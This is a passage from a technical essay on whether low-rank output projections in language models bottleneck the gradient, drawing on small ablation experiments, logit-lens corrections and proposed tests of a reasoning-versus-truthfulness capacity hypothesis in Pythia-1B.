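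Murugan offers a simpler explanation. In a text of 64 identical symbols, all 64 occurrences come from a single random draw, so with the largest vocabulary the model saw each symbol in only about five separate texts. Murugan tested this effect with a small model that had to learn a fixed but arbitrary partner for each symbol. Accuracy was 100% when each symbol's 128 occurrences were spread across 128 texts, but 26.6% when they came from only two. Repeating a symbol 64 times made no difference when the number of separate texts was held constant.

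This shows that SpamLang changes the amount of independent data along with the vocabulary, so its failures are weak evidence for a gradient bottleneck. It does not prove that the lack of data caused those failures. Murugan's small model had only an embedding and a linear layer, and its pairs were arbitrary, so it could not predict them by copying. A transformer could in principle learn a general rule for copying the previous symbol, which would need fewer texts per symbol.

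### Restricting only the gradient

In Godey and Artzi's main experiment, a narrower projection changes both the model's predictions and the gradient that reaches its layers. Murugan therefore built a version that changes only the gradient. The model computes its scores with the full output projection and updates that projection normally, but the gradient it sends back to the layers passes through a lower-rank version of the projection. Murugan rescaled this gradient to its usual size so that the layers would not receive smaller updates, and tuned the learning rate in each condition.

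The table compares this intervention with a projection that has low rank in both directions, as in Godey and Artzi's experiment. The values are average increases in validation loss over five training runs.

| Model | Full rank | Remaining rank | Only the gradient restricted | Predictions and gradient restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level model | 32 | 16 | 0.0634 | 0.1443 |
| Byte-level model | 32 | 8 | 0.0804 | 0.1834 |
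| Byte-level model | 32 | 4 | 0.2016 | 0.2928 |
| Subword model | 96 | 48 | 0.0586 | 0.1795 |

In the subword model, halving the rank of the gradient raised the loss by 0.0586, or perplexity by about 6%. Halving the rank of the whole projection raised perplexity by about 20%. In the byte-level model, the restricted gradient alone produced 44% of the total increase at rank 16 and 69% at the more severe restriction of rank 4.

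The 95% interval for the increase of 0.0586 is 0.0167 to 0.1005. But Murugan had used one of the five runs to choose the learning rates, and without it the interval is −0.0046 to 0.1108, which includes zero. The difference between the two interventions is more certain. Restricting the predictions as well increased the loss in every run, and the interval for the extra loss in the subword model is still above zero without the tuning run (0.0744 to 0.1756).

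These results suggest that much of the harm from a low-rank projection comes from limiting what the model can predict, or from other changes to the projection, such as having fewer weights. They don't establish whether an ordinary output projection restricts the gradient harmfully, because Murugan removed gradient directions that normally reach the layers, while Godey and Artzi's claim is about directions that never do.

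Murugan also tested how much the output projection's update depends on the part of the error that cannot reach the layers. Removing that part from the update raised the loss of the byte-level model from 2.262 to 2.887, more than any of the restrictions in the table. Sending it to earlier layers by extra routes gave no reliable improvement over well-tuned ordinary training. Adding up to 3,840 output classes that were never correct did not harm learning, but a model can quickly learn to ignore such classes. A real increase in vocabulary is more demanding because the new tokens are sometimes correct.

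These experiments were very small. The subword model has 2.26 million parameters and trained on 1.23 million tokens per run, so the balance between the two kinds of harm may be different in Pythia-1B. The experiments also measured only next-token loss. If a narrow output harms all predictions a little, scores on both benchmarks should fall, which would not produce a negative correlation between them.

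### How many directions a readout needs

Amin's hypothesis assumes that Pythia-1B has no directions to spare at the output. Work on the logit lens with a trained linear correction gives some indirect evidence about this. In a model of width $d$, the correction normally has $d^2$ weights. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, restricted it to the form

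$$I + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}\,BA ,$$

where $I$ leaves the hidden state unchanged, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $BA$ can adjust it along at most $r$ directions.

In the late layers of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, a correction along 64 directions was nearly as good as an unrestricted one. The two lenses agreed on the most likely token in 88.8% of cases at the final layer, compared with 56.7% at the first layer and 70.3% on average. The late-layer result fits the view that the last layers convert hidden states into a format for the output projection, because it suggests that most of the remaining conversion needs only a few directions.

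The identity matrix $I$ still passes all 768 entries to the output projection, and only the adjustment has a low rank, so this result does not show that 64 directions are enough to predict the next token. When Godey and Artzi did impose a limit of 64 directions ($D = 64$), their model learned more slowly than those with wider projections.

Pettyjohn and colleagues' other finding is more useful for judging claims about capacity. The unrestricted correction appeared to use almost all of its directions, and keeping only the 64 strongest raised the final-layer error by 54%. But a correction trained with only 64 directions from the start came within 7% of the unrestricted one. A matrix can therefore appear to use nearly all of its directions without needing them all. Evidence that the output projection of Pythia-1B uses all 2,048 dimensions would not by itself show that the model lacks capacity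 for truthfulness.

### Separating the explanations of the final-layer drop

The drop in coupling at the final layer could come from limited capacity at the output, as Amin proposes. The last layer could also specialise in predicting the next token, which would move apart prompts with different continuations. Or it could remove part of the shared component, for instance by cancelling massive activations, which would lower the cosine similarity between any two classes.

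These explanations correspond to different changes in the vectors. In the earlier example, the class means are $m + a$ and $m + b$, where $a$ and $b$ start with length 1 and at right angles. The drop in Pythia-1B can occur if the length of the shared component $m$ shrinks from 3.2 to 2.1, as it would if the last layer removed part of it. It can also occur if $a$ and $b$ grow to a length of about 1.5, as next-token specialisation might cause.

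Amin doesn't specify how a lack of capacity should change the vectors, but a conflict between reasoning and truthfulness would presumably make $a$ and $b$ point in more opposed directions. That cannot produce the whole drop in this example, because the cosine would only fall to 0.822 even if $a$ and $b$ became exactly opposite. For the full drop, $a$ and $b$ would have to start out pointing in similar directions, or their lengths would have to change as well.

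A researcher can measure these changes directly, because the last layer only adds its attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream. She would estimate $m$ from a large sample of other text and calculate how much each addition shortens $m$, lengthens $a$ and $b$, or changes the angle between them. She should do this before the final normalisation, which would hide changes in absolute length.

To find out why the vectors change, she also needs better prompts. They could all be yes-or-no questions of similar length that end in "Answer:". One class would cover common misconceptions, another would require short deductions, and two would be controls, such as questions about cooking and about the weather. Pythia-1B will get many answers wrong, so she should group the prompts by the token the model ranks first, not by the correct answer. With a few hundred prompts in each group, she could compare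 classes that lead to the same token and classes that lead to different ones.

Godey and Artzi's eight models are close to ideal for studying the effect of capacity because they have the same layer design and differ in the rank of the output projection. The explanations predict different results.

| Test | Limited capacity | Next-token specialisation | Loss of the shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
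| Control classes instead of reasoning and truthfulness | Smaller drop | Similar drop if the next tokens differ | Similar drop |
| Same predicted token for both classes | Drop remains | Drop mostly disappears | Drop remains |
| Shared component subtracted at every layer | Drop remains | Distance between the means still grows | Drop disappears |
| Higher rank of the output projection | Drop shrinks | Little change | Little change |

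The control classes are the easiest place to start because they require no training. If the cosine similarity between cooking and weather questions falls as much at the last layer as the similarity between reasoning and truthfulness, the drop gives no reason to suspect a conflict between reasoning and truthfulness. More than one explanation may also be partly right. For example, if the last layer prepares the next token, it might remove the shared component because that component does not help to choose between tokens.

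The low-rank models provide another test of whether next-token specialisation causes the drop. When $D$ is 32, the output projection uses only 32 directions of the final hidden state. Changes in the other directions do not affect the loss, so training can adapt the last layer's output to the next token only along those 32. If specialisation causes the drop, the drop should appear mainly in the directions that the projection uses. Loss of the shared component could affect either the used or the unused directions.

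Researchers could use the same eight models to test Amin's claim about benchmark scores without dividing by width. If a narrow output makes reasoning and truthfulness compete, TruthfulQA scores should improve relative to HellaSwag as $D$ increases. The difference may be hard to detect. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score of 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and models trained on only 11 billion tokens may all score about the same. Researchers would probably need to train the models longer and do several runs for each value of $D$.
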